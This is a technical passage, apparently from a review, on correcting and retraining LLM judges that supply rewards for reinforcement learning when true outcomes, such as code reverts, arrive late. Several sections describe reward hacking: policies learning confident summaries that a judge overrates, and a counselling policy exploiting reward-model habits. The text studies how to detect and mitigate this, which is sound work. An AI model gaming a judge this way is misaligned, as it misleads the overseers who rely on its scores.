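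The forward correction beat the program's verdicts by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using the second model directly as the judge did worse than using the program every time, and it left the Llama model less accurate than before training.

In another test, the researchers flipped correct rewards at random, more often for some answer formats than for others, which breaks the assumption of equal error rates. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. Accuracy reached 31.2% with the reward correction and 31.9% with the forward variant.

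The gains are real, but the error-rate correction may not have caused them, because the corrected runs also dropped the usual group normalisation. When all the answers to a prompt fail, ordinary normalisation gives the policy nothing to learn from, while the forward variant makes all of them less likely. That alone could help, and it would also explain why the forward variant worked about equally well when the researchers gave it the wrong false negative rate. A better test would train on raw verdicts with the same fixed scale and treatment of the mean as the corrected runs.

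Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the reward formula to an agent that operates a desktop by clicking and typing. The judge, a small vision-language model, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They measured its error rates on a third of their own tasks, separately for each operating system, and trained on the others. These are the success rates when they trained one agent per system:

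| Benchmark | Untrained | Raw verdicts | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 0.084 | 0.149 | 0.203 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 0.331 | 0.357 | 0.442 |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 0.283 | 0.418 | 0.432 |

The correction also helped on all three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 2.0 points, when they trained a single agent for all systems. The proof above does not apply directly because they used PPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group mean. But each agent had one fixed pair of error rates, so the correction could change only the size of its average update. Training on raw verdicts with a higher learning rate might have worked as well. They reported no error bars, and the error rates date from before training and may no longer have been accurate by the end.

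### Residual correction

None of the corrections so far uses the outcome of the change that the policy is learning from. Residual correction does, where that outcome exists:

reward = m + (D / e) · (Y − m)

Here m is the calibrated score and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0. D is 1 if the outcome is available and 0 if not, and e is the probability that it becomes available. If the outcome is missing, the reward is m. Otherwise the formula adds the residual, Y - m, multiplied by 1 / e so that it also accounts for the changes whose outcomes are missing.

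The coding agent gives a natural use for this. It makes four attempts at a task, but the project can merge only one. If a program picks that one at random, e is 0.25 for each attempt. For an attempt that the judge passed, m is 0.77, and the possible rewards are

- 0.77 if the program doesn't pick it
- 0.77 + 4 × (1 − 0.77) = 1.69 if the program picks it and the maintainers keep it
- 0.77 + 4 × (0 − 0.77) = −2.31 if the program picks it and they revert it

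A bad change earns 0.75 × 0.77 + 0.25 × (−2.31) = 0 on average, and a good one earns 0.75 × 0.77 + 0.25 × 1.69 = 1. These averages stay at 0 and 1 even if m is wrong. If the map gives 0.95 to bad changes with confident summaries, they earn 0.95 three times out of four and −2.85 otherwise, which still averages 0. Error-rate correction can't do this, because it doesn't use data on which confident summaries belong to bad code.

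The method instead needs the right e and a resolution that doesn't depend on the outcome. Random selection provides both if the developer waits until day 30. Using reverts as they arrive would make resolution depend on the outcome, because bad changes would resolve sooner. The selection must also include changes that the judge rates highly. Schultzberg warns that once scores alone decide what to release, nobody can see whether high scores still predict good outcomes, and recommends testing a random share of those releases.

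A wrong m makes the reward noisier but not biased. For a given outcome, the variance that the missing outcomes add is

(1 − e) / e · (Y − m)²

With e = 0.25 and m = 0.77, the added variance is 1.78 for a bad change and 0.16 for a good one, so surprising outcomes cause most of the noise. Averaged over all the changes in the running example, the added variance is about 0.51, compared with 0.60 for error-rate correction. At this rate of resolution, the developer can therefore drop the assumption about equal error rates without increasing the noise. If only 5% of changes had outcomes, the added variance would be about 3.3, and a failure that the judge had passed would receive a reward of −14.6.

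The project merges fewer poor changes if the program picks passed attempts more often. With two passes and two fails, the program could pick each pass with probability 0.4 and each fail with probability 0.1. But a good change that the judge failed then gets a reward of 0.20 + 10 × 0.80 = 8.2 when the program picks it.

Limiting such extreme rewards brings the bias back. If the trainer raises every reward below −1 to −1, a bad change that the judge passed earns 0.75 × 0.77 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.33 on average instead of 0.

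Dividing by the group's standard deviation (σ) has a similar effect. Suppose two attempts pass and two fail, and the program picks one that passed. If the maintainers keep it, the rewards are 1.69, 0.77, 0.20 and 0.20, with a σ of 0.61. If the maintainers revert it, the rewards are −2.31, 0.77, 0.20 and 0.20, with a σ of 1.19. Dividing by σ therefore gives a revert about half the weight of a keep. Ye and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in forecasts, and the remedy is also the same, which is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by σ.

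Landesberg and Narayan use this formula to estimate a policy's average performance, and they prove that, under its assumptions, no regular estimator does better in large samples. The formula seems to be untested as a training reward.

### A second update at resolution

Residual correction gives the right reward on day 30, but a developer who uses interim rewards has already trained on the change by then. One option is to make a second update with only the difference between the outcome and the interim reward. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the policy gave to output y on day 0, and π₃₀(y) for its probability on day 30. The two updates are

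day 0: step size × r × ∇ log π₀(y)

day 30: step size × w × (Y − r) × ∇ log π₃₀(y), where w = π₃₀(y) / π₀(y)

Here r is the interim reward, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. If the policy hadn't changed between the two updates, w would be 1 and both directions would be the same. The updates would then add up to step size × Y × ∇ log π₀(y), as if the outcome had been the reward from the start.

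In practice, the policy has changed by the time the true outcome is known. Suppose a policy chooses between a good and a bad kind of change, and its only parameter is the log-odds of choosing the bad kind. With a step size of 1, an update on a bad change moves the parameter by (1 − p) times the reward, where p is the probability of choosing the bad kind. On day 0, p is 0.5, so a false pass raises the parameter by 0.5. By day 30, other false passes have raised p to 0.9. The maintainers then revert the change, so Y − r = −1, and w, the ratio of the current probability to the original one, is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The second update lowers the parameter by 1.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.18, which undoes only 36% of the first.

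The second update, weighted by w, is still a correct step for the current policy. The old policy produced bad changes half the time, so the average correction per output was 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. If the current policy wrote new changes and got −1 for each bad one, the average would also be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. However, returning the policy to where it would have been takes further training.

It can be harder to repair the mistake when the judge wrongly failed a good change. The policy may now write that change a tenth as often as before, so w is 0.1 and the correction is small.

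The weight w can become very large for long outputs. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.5% more likely, the whole output has become about 147 times more likely, so a few outputs can dominate the update. Landesberg and Narayan had poor results when they used such weights to evaluate one policy from another's answers. With the raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1%, meaning that the data carried less information than 1% as many equally weighted answers. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the method still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. The old policy had seldom written the kinds of answer that the new one preferred, and weighting could not make up for the missing data. Two versions of one policy 60 updates apart may be more alike than the policies in that test, so the test shows a possible risk here but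 doesn't measure it directly.

Trainers usually compute the ratio for each token separately and ignore updates that would move it further outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This is less exact but much more stable. It also suits the correction of false passes, because if an output has become more likely since day 0, updates can still lower its probability until it is clearly less likely than it was then.

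With group-normalised advantages, the second update has to use each attempt's new advantage minus its old one. In the first example of four attempts, the advantages were +1, +1, −1, −1 and should have been +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, so the second update uses +0.73, −1.58, +0.42 and +0.42.

The second update works well with residual correction. If the interim reward was the calibrated score m, the remaining correction on day 30 is (D / e) · (Y − m). This is zero for attempts the program didn't pick. For a picked attempt that the judge had passed, it is −3.08 after a revert and +0.92 otherwise. If the map is right, these corrections average zero over changes that the judge scores the same. The second update then teaches the policy only about differences that the judge missed.

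No published experiment appears to test this kind of late update on a language model. In a game, where one episode contains many steps, a developer can avoid the problem by setting the final value of the judge's potential function to the real score.

### Mixing the judge's score with the outcome

The judge can be useful even when every outcome is available. If the maintainers revert all four attempts at a task, the outcomes are all 0, so after group normalisation the policy has nothing to learn from them. The judge may still be able to identify which attempt came closest to succeeding.

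Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose a rule called HERO, which lets the judge rank outputs only within bands set by a verifier. Their verifier was a program that compared mathematical answers with a reference solution. For the coding agent, the outcome would take its place. The rule first rescales the judge's scores separately among the outputs that passed the verifier and among those that failed:

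q = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The reward is then

- −α + 2αq if the verifier failed the output
- (1 − β) + 2βq if the verifier passed it

With α and β both at 0.05, failures earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and successes earn between 0.95 and 1.05, so a failure always earns less than a success, whatever score the judge gives.

For example, suppose the maintainers keep one of four changes, and the judge gives the three reverted ones 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The reverted changes then receive rewards of 0.05, 0 and −0.05, and the kept change receives 0.95, since a lone success counts as the lowest in its band. The group-normalised advantages are +1.73 for the kept change and −0.45, −0.58 and −0.70 for the others. The outcome determines which change is reinforced, and the judge's scores create small differences among the reverted ones.

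Tao and colleagues compared HERO with training on the judge alone and on the verifier alone. The judge was AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions. These are average accuracies in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training problems | Test problems | Judge only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
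| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO also had the highest average in all six comparisons with a second, weaker model. Tao and colleagues checked the judge on other models' answers to one of the two hard-to-verify test sets. At its most lenient threshold, it passed 46% of the wrong answers, so a poor judge can apparently help if the verifier limits its influence. A judge with ten times as many parameters gave no clear improvement. Most of the benefit came from ranking the failures, which on its own raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easy test problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on a hard set.

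The bands offer less protection when all the outputs in a group fail. Within a single band, the reward is an increasing linear function of the judge's score, so the earlier proof applies: group-normalised advantages are the same as if the judge's score were the whole reward, however narrow the band is. With scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the best-rated failure gets an advantage of +1.52. If the judge scores confident summaries highly, the policy learns to write them on the tasks it can't solve. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation would keep the judge's effect proportional to the width of the band.

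HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on how widely the judge's scores vary. Tao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy test problems and from 69.4% to 73.2% on the hard set. The factor can have a real effect only if the trainer applies it after normalising or doesn't divide by σ. Otherwise, by the same proof, it cancels and the gain must be chance.

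A different rule multiplies the two signals. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a planner, a model that writes out reasoning for a second, fixed model to follow. Their reward was

0.5 × verifier's result + 0.5 × judge's score × uplift

The uplift is the fixed model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. Reasoning that the judge rates at 0.9 adds 0.18 to the reward if it raises the success rate by 0.4, and nothing if it makes no difference. If it lowers the success rate by 0.5, the reward falls by 0.225, while equally harmful reasoning rated at 0.1 reduces the reward by only 0.025. The rule therefore gives the largest penalties to harmful reasoning that the judge rates highly, which is the kind of error that policies tend to exploit.

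This raised average accuracy across three models by 2.0 to 2.6 points on programming and by 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics, compared with training on the verifier alone. The comparison adds the judge's score and the uplift at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Measuring uplift also takes repeated trials with and without the reasoning, which is easy when a program checks the answer in seconds but impractical when each trial takes 30 days.

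Score bands are easier to use with delayed outcomes, since a trainer can apply them to stored changes once the maintainers have decided. But they treat every outcome as an accurate measure of a change's quality. If the maintainers discard a good change because of a redesign, the bands rank it below any poor change that survived. A developer whose outcomes depend heavily on luck should average over many changes or leave out those reverted for a known reason unrelated to their quality.

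## Retrain the judge on resolved outcomes

A calibration map can lower the reward for a score, but it can't separate a sound change from a faulty one if the judge gives both the same score. Retraining can teach the judge to tell them apart, provided its input contains some sign of the fault. In the running example, the maintainers reverted 32 of the 140 changes that the judge had passed. A developer would retrain the judge on those 32 changes and the 108 that survived.

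The developer can rewrite the judge's instructions or train its weights. Rewriting the instructions takes about a hundred resolved changes, and engineers can read the new instructions and undo them. Training the weights takes thousands of outcomes, but a small trained judge is fast and can learn patterns that nobody has put into words. Both methods improve only the scores given afterward, though the new judge can also rescore stored changes that are still waiting for an outcome.

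### Rewriting the instructions

Shahidi and colleagues automated the rewriting in a loop:

1. The judge applies its current instructions to about 125 stored changes with known outcomes.
2. A program measures agreement with the outcomes, using Scott's pi.
3. For each disagreement, a language model reads the judge's reasoning next to the outcome and proposes edits. Every new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one, which keeps the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything.
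4. The model applies the edits within a length limit, and the loop starts again.
5. After at most five rounds, a separate set of changes decides which version to keep.

They first tried this on the tasks with hidden tests, where the outcomes were reliable. The agent had attempted 579 of them, and 417 of its attempts contained some code, of which 64 failed. The judge compared each attempt with the solution that engineers had merged, but did not see the tests. The researchers tried one judge that scores five weighted checks and another that only passes or fails. These are the results on the 85 test tasks, 13 of them failures:

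| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five checks, original instructions | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Five checks, rewritten | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Pass or fail, original instructions | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Pass or fail, rewritten | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The rewritten judge with five checks has the highest agreement of the four. The rewritten pass-or-fail judge might still make the better reward, because it passes fewer bad attempts. The test included 13 failures, and the two judges differ by about one attempt, which is too little to show which makes the better reward. The possible difference is still a reason to be careful about what the loop maximises, since Scott's pi treats passing a bad attempt and failing a good one alike.

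Netflix uses a target that doesn't. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe judges that check short texts telling viewers why a title might suit them. Their rewriting procedure maximises

3 × share of bad texts failed + share of good texts passed + share of bad texts failed for the right reason

Without the last term, the rewritten code judge with five checks would score 3 × 0.64 + 0.95 = 2.87 and the rewritten pass-or-fail code judge would score 3 × 0.73 + 0.90 = 3.09, so their order would reverse.

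The last term is there because a judge can reach the right verdict by accident. When human raters at Netflix fail a text, they write down why, and another model compares the judge's reason with theirs. People who checked 300 of these comparisons agreed with the model 98.6% of the time. On one of the three criteria, rewriting the judge's instructions from verdicts alone made it worse at catching bad texts in every round, so the procedure went back to roughly the original instructions. Using both verdicts and reasons improved on the original instructions. A revert comes with a reason only if a maintainer writes one, so Shahidi and colleagues advise teams to ask reviewers why they abandon a change.

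The forecasting company UniPat AI (2026) describes a related method in a press release. It scores models' reasoning on many candidate criteria and keeps those whose scores agree best with a ranking of the models based on resolved forecasts. For politics it kept 20 criteria, including whether the forecaster treats the absence of news as evidence. The company then uses the criteria to score forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, so the scores serve as an interim reward. The press release doesn't compare this reward with any other. The company's leaderboard covers 12 models, and if the search used only those, some criteria would match the ranking by chance.

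### Outcomes that the judge could not have foreseen

A rewriting loop turns disagreements between the judge and the recorded outcomes into rules, so an outcome that had nothing to do with the code can produce a bad rule. Suppose a maintainer closes a sound change because a colleague has just merged the same fix. The judge passed the change but the record lists it as abandoned, so the loop searches for a fault in code that has none.

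Shahidi and colleagues therefore filter the outcomes first. A second model, the teacher, reads the judge's input together with the outcome. If the input explains the outcome, the teacher writes an explanation that the rewriting step uses later. If not, the teacher abstains and the loop drops the change. The teacher may also reverse a label that the input clearly contradicts, but it did so for only 2 of 512 changes.

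Those 512 changes came from an agent that makes programs run faster. The teacher abstained on 60% of the changes abandoned after code review, 32% of those abandoned as drafts and 5.5% of those that landed. Reviewers' comments partly support its choices. Among changes abandoned after review for a stated reason, reviewers named a fault visible in the code for 13 of the 19 the teacher kept. The remaining comments mentioned duplicates, superseded work or a program that closes stale changes. But reviewers also named a visible fault for 14 of the 38 changes the teacher dropped, so the filter discarded a fair amount of useful evidence.

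The teacher abstained most consistently in the hidden-test experiment, after the researchers removed the merged solution from the judge's input. It could not explain 12 of the 13 failures, and its reason each time was that the code reads as correct and the failure shows up only in the tests. The two teams of engineers who reviewed such failures also missed nearly all of them, though they spent only about five minutes on each attempt.

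Each team also missed 10 of the 11 failures that the teacher had kept and explained. Either the teacher found faults that engineers miss when they have only five minutes, or knowing the outcome led it to invent faults. The researchers could check five of its claims mechanically, and four were correct, which is very weak evidence for the first explanation.

An outcome that nobody can explain may still be partly predictable. After rewriting, the judge without the merged solution caught 5 of those 13 failures. The teacher could explain only one of the 13, so at least four of the five that the judge caught were failures the teacher couldn't explain. The judge may have used weak signs, such as which part of the program the change touched, or it may have caught them by chance.

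Dropping unexplained failures also distorts the judge's probabilities. Suppose 100 changes look equally clean, and the maintainers keep 77 and revert 23 for reasons outside the judge's input. If the teacher drops the 23, only successes remain, and the judge learns to give such changes a probability near 1 instead of 0.77. A developer can write instructions from filtered outcomes but should fit the calibration map and measure the error rates on all outcomes. Shahidi and colleagues similarly chose the final instructions using unfiltered changes. A judge trained to predict probabilities needs less filtering because luck averages out over thousands of outcomes. For either kind of judge, it is safe to leave out changes whose recorded outcome is unrelated to their quality, such as those the stale-change program closed regardless of content.

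The filter is much worse at removing bad changes recorded as good. In another test, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels on 185 changes and ran the teacher on the result. The last row of the table follows from their totals:

| True outcome | Label | Changes | Kept by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed | Abandoned (wrong) | 24 | 11 |
| Abandoned | Abandoned | 73 | 57 |
| Abandoned | Landed (wrong) | 22 | 19 |
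| Landed | Landed | 66 | about 60 |

The share of wrong labels fell from 25% to 20% overall. It fell from 25% to 16% among changes labelled "abandoned", but only from 25% to 24% among those labelled "landed". Wrong "landed" labels matter more for a judge that supplies rewards, because each one teaches the judge to pass that kind of fault, and a policy trained on the judge will then produce more of it. Real records contain such labels whenever a fault takes longer than 30 days to surface.

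The team using the judge cared most about not losing good changes, so the teacher's instructions were written to produce this asymmetry. A developer who wants a training reward should instead instruct the teacher to be more suspicious of successes than of failures, then repeat the label-flipping test to see whether the change worked.

### Training the weights

To train a judge's weights, the developer needs far more outcomes and has to know which piece of work each one belongs to. Wang and colleagues had 38,241 conversations between users and the coding agent OpenHands, which they cut into 151,837 segments. A segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. One merge can contain code from several segments as well as the user's own edits, so they traced the merged code back:

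1. They searched the output of the agent's tools for the identifiers of commits. They counted only output showing that the agent had created the commit, because it also reads and mentions commits by other people.
2. They matched these identifiers with the commits in the proposed change that the user later merged or rejected.
3. They compared the lines that each commit added or modified with the final merged version.
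4. They divided the number of lines still present by the number the segment had written.

If a segment produced 200 lines and 150 of them are in the merged version, its code survival is 0.75. Code survival measures how much of the code lasts until the merge, whereas the outcome in the running example is whether a change lasts 30 days after the merge. Wang and colleagues left segments without a survival label when the link was uncertain, which is partly why only 4% of segments have one.

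The judge also learned from segments without a known outcome, by predicting other features of them. A large language model first annotated every segment for 24 features, without seeing any outcomes. Thirteen describe the agent's mistakes, such as insufficient testing or repeating an action that keeps failing. Most of the others describe the user's next message, for example a request to undo the work. The judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, then learned to predict the features for all segments and the outcome for the few that had one.

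The features were much more informative on benchmarks than in real use. On benchmarks, where tests decided success, success rates were 14 to 21 percentage points lower when there were faults such as insufficient testing. In real conversations, the success rate was almost the same with or without insufficient testing. It was 5 points lower when there was a misunderstood request, 13 points lower when there was a request to undo the work, and slightly higher when there was a repeated failed action.

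Wang and colleagues measured the judges by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random successful segment above a random unsuccessful one (0.5 if the judge is guessing).

| Training data | AUC for merges | AUC for code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The judges trained only on benchmark tasks predicted what people would keep no better than chance. This is the study's strongest result, and it means a developer can't train a judge of real outcomes using only tasks that have tests.

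Wang and colleagues also conclude that survival is a better label than merging, since its judge reached a higher AUC (0.69 versus 0.58) with fewer labels. This conclusion is less certain, because each judge was predicting its own kind of outcome, and without the features the two labels did equally well. The 0.69 also depends on counting a segment as a success only if all its code survived. The AUC was 0.54 when a segment counted as a success if at least half survived, and 0.51 when the judge had to predict the exact share. Survival does have the clear advantage of distinguishing good work from bad within a single merge.

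They then used the judges to choose among eight attempts at each benchmark task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the top-scored attempt was right 73.8% of the time with the features and 63.6% without them, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Over all 500 tasks, the judge with the features beat random choice by just under 5 points. The features also made the judge's performance depend less on which agent it was scoring. On Opus's attempts alone, the judge without features did 8.1 points worse than a random choice, and the one with features did 2.6 points better. But a version with an AUC of only 0.54 on real survival was still right 72.1% of the time on the 148 tasks, so success at choosing among benchmark attempts is poor evidence that a judge can predict real outcomes.

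A last experiment compared the judge with the outcomes it had learned from. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments, chosen in three different ways, and tested it on the same 500 tasks:

| Segments used for fine-tuning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 46.2% |
| Highest scores from the judge | 47.8% |
| All code survived | 50.4% |

The model fine-tuned on the judge's selection solved six more tasks than the model without fine-tuning, which could easily be chance. Selecting by actual survival worked better, so once an outcome is known, it is worth using directly to train the policy as well as to retrain the judge.

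Neither Wang and colleagues nor Shahidi and colleagues used their judge as the reward in reinforcement learning. Choosing among eight finished attempts puts little optimization pressure on a judge, because the agent doesn't change in response to the scores. Both studies are good evidence that real outcomes can make a judge more accurate on work similar to what it learned from, but neither measured how long it stays accurate once a policy trains on it.

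### When to retrain, and on which records

Retraining a judge on current work can make it worse on older work. Shahidi and colleagues retrained the performance agent's judge because the agent's workflow had changed since the judge's instructions were written. On 17 current changes not used in the rewriting, agreement (Scott's pi) rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 changes from older workflows, it fell from 0.50 to −0.02, and the new judge caught 3 of the 8 bad changes, while the old judge had caught 6.

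These samples are very small, and the 95% interval for the gain on current changes runs from 0.00 to 0.74. Most of that gain came from passing more good changes. On the larger set of 43 current changes, including some used to choose the instructions, the new judge still had a false positive rate of 48%.

The old judge's influence on the labels can't explain the improvement, because agreement also rose on the 36 changes that predate its verdicts, from 0.05 to 0.44. On all 43 changes, it rose from 0.07 to 0.38.

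How much old data to keep depends on what the policy might do next. Old records of work the agent no longer does are of little use, but old records of a fault remain useful because the policy can return to that fault once the judge stops penalising it. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise. Its system writes new instructions from the records that arrived since the last rewrite and chooses among candidates using the records from the round before, so new instructions also have to work on slightly older cases.

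They compare two ways of deciding when to retrain. The first retrains at growing intervals, for example after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 records. The second retrains when the average error over the latest records exceeds a threshold, then waits for a full set of new records before it can retrain again. In tests on chatbot conversations that people had rated, repeated rewriting restored a judge's accuracy after the mix of conversations changed, but no timing or rewriting method was best in every setting. The ratings were available immediately, so the tests didn't include the delay before true outcomes are known.

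The coding agent's developer could set an error threshold and retrain the judge whenever it overstates the success rate by more than 0.25 across 50 new outcomes. The judge overstated the rate by 0.10 before the policy trained on it and by 0.35 afterwards. The threshold would trigger retraining about 1% of the time if the overstatement were still 0.10 and about 89% of the time once it had reached 0.35. But those 50 outcomes come from the policy as it was a month ago. A fixed schedule avoids some of this lag, and retraining a prompt on a hundred stored changes takes little enough compute to do every week.

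If the judge runs on somebody else's service, its error may also rise because the provider updated the model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labeled items. Since the items never change, a shift in their scores can come only from the judge. If the scores shift, going back to the earlier version of the judge may be enough. If they stay the same while errors on new work increase, the new work is different, and the developer needs outcomes from the current policy. Old resolved changes can serve as the fixed set.

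At Netflix, Kong and colleagues collect about 300 new human ratings a week during tests, add them to the benchmark for the judges, and start a rewrite of the judges' instructions when agreement falls below a threshold. A person reviews the new version before it goes live. They keep the numbers of good and bad examples in the benchmark roughly equal, because failures are rare in live traffic and the benchmark would otherwise contain too few. That is sensible for rewriting instructions, but a calibration map fitted on a balanced set would underestimate how often real outputs succeed.

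### Accepting or rejecting the new judge

The old and new judges should score the same resolved changes, and neither should have learned from any of them. Suppose there are 200, of which 80 are bad. The old judge passes 32 of the 80. The new one catches 14 of those but passes 4 that the old one caught, which lowers the false positive rate from 0.40 to 22 / 80, or 0.28. Only the 18 bad changes on which the judges disagree help show which is better. If the judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The test on 17 current changes included only 9 bad ones, of which the new judge caught five and the old judge four, and that is far too few to show which is better.

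The test changes should come from the latest policy whose outcomes are known, and attempts at one task should never be split between training and test. Accuracy on a general benchmark is no substitute for accuracy on these changes. Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on prompts from the training set was a useful guide to the quality of the policy trained with it, but its accuracy on a public benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), correlated negatively with the policy's improvement. *RewardBench 2* warns that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good training. It recommends applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own data instead of using the finished model.

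The spread of the scores matters as well as their accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a newer version of Mistral-Small replaced the one that had been reviewing research proposals. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. If a judge did this to the coding agent's work, and the scores within a group were independent, all four attempts at a task would get that same score 0.93⁴ = 75% of the time. The policy would learn nothing from those groups. A calibration map can fix scores that are all too high or too low, but it can't separate attempts that got the same score.

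The best test is to train a policy on the new judge, although this too can mislead. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges trained for the task with off-the-shelf models of the same size, rating the resulting policies on a separate reference scale. Among judges that reason before answering, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542. A short trial would therefore have made the trained judge look better. Among judges that answer directly, the trained judge's policy was better throughout, peaking at 961 compared with 476 for the off-the-shelf judge's. In a separate comparison of versions of one judge, the version that was most accurate on fixed data did not produce the best policy.

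A developer can't wait 30 days for the result of every trial. Tasks with hidden tests can replace the real outcome, as long as the trial lasts about as many updates as the policy will go through before the next retraining. Such a trial would detect a judge that a policy can quickly learn to fool, but not one that misjudges what maintainers want to keep.

The old calibration map and error rates don't apply to the new judge, so the developer has to estimate them again on changes that the new judge didn't learn from. It is also best to switch judges between groups, because if both judges scored attempts in the same group, some attempts would get higher rewards just for being scored by the more lenient judge.

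### New exploits after retraining

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retrained a reward model on the exact behaviours that a policy had exploited, but a policy trained on the new version found other behaviours to exploit. Their policy answers patients' messages as a counsellor. The reward model was trained on psychologists' choices between pairs of replies. During the policy's training, the reward model's scores kept rising, while ratings on a separate benchmark, on a scale from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay".

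In a parallel run, a language model had listed 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. The researchers used the list to build about 15,000 new pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply had none of the habits and the other had at least one. They added these to the 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The policy trained on the new reward model went through the same rise and decline, but most of the 15 bad habits listed this time were different. Many of the old habits had made replies longer, whereas one new habit was answering with a word or two, such as "Night." Asking several questions at once was on both lists, so retraining had not fully removed even a known fault.

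The preferred replies also had to score well under the original reward model, so the new one probably inherited some of the original's biases. The retraining could correct only habits that a language model had detected, because language models supplied the labels. Real outcomes would avoid both problems, but the training data would still include only those faults that some earlier policy had already produced. The coding agent could train on a new exploit for 60 updates before the first complete outcomes reveal it.

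The researchers' main method responds much sooner. Every five updates, a language model reads 32 of the policy's outputs with their scores and may add one habit to a list of penalized habits. Another model checks all outputs against the list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each habit it finds. With the original reward model, this raised the peak benchmark rating to 3.92, and the rating was still 3.80 after 200 updates. The model that proposed the penalties also gave the ratings, but two other models gave the same ranking. The penalties also helped with the retrained reward model.

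For the coding agent, the developer could use penalties between retrainings. If a few early reverts point to the same fault, the developer can penalise it that day and add the examples to the judge's training data once their outcomes are complete. Group normalisation doesn't cancel the penalties, because they apply to only some of the attempts in a group. But they work only for faults that a model can recognise by reading the change, so a fault that shows up only in production will go unpenalised until the maintainers find it.

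## Study one complete case: a game agent rewarded by a judge fitted to outcomes

In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) fitted a judge to final scores in a strategy game, then used it to reward a language model that plays the game. They also kept the real final score in the calculation. The engineers who fitted judges to real code outcomes never trained a policy on those judges. Every game ended before the agent trained on it, so the game experiment didn't have to handle delayed outcomes, but it is still probably the closest published experiment to the whole procedure.

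### A score that misleads

Freeciv is an open-source game modelled on Sid Meier's Civilization. Players build cities, research technologies, raise armies, and negotiate or fight with each other. The agent, Qwen3-8B, controlled one of four players for 120 turns and aimed for a high final score. The game's built-in bots controlled the other three.

The game shows a running score that counts things like citizens, technologies and wonders. Using this score as an interim reward can penalise good play. Under the main rules, a city that produces Settlers loses two citizens, so expansion lowers the score immediately and brings benefits only later.

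Liu and colleagues call two positions a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher current score leads to the lower final score. Under the main rules, 26% of the pairs they could classify were traps. The rate was 55% in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last tenth. Across eight games, the rate ranged from 8% in backgammon to 68% in Othello.

Those pairs came from different Freeciv games, so the traps might only reflect differences between maps. To check, Liu and colleagues paired training games that started from the same saved position and compared them at the same turn. Up to turn 69, 18% to 23% of these pairs were traps, and after that 7% to 10% were. The running score therefore misleads even when the map and the opponents are identical.

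### Outcomes from replayed positions

To find out what a position was worth, a program restored it and let the game continue:

1. It saved the complete state of the game at some turn.
2. It restored that state eight times, with a different random seed each time.
3. The bots played every side to the end, including the agent's.
4. The average of the eight final scores for the agent's side became the position's outcome.

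Averaging eight runs cuts the variance due to luck to an eighth. Liu and colleagues also used a pair for training only if the two averages differed by more than twice their standard error. For labels from the agent's own games, which were played once, the final scores had to differ by at least six points.

The replays have weaknesses too. They measure the score the bots would reach from a position, and a better player might score higher. They are also less reliable in longer games. In a separate test with ten games of each length, the replay average had a correlation of 0.98 with the real final score in 60-turn games, but only 0.58 in 80-turn games. The running score's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.12.

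### Training the judge on outcomes

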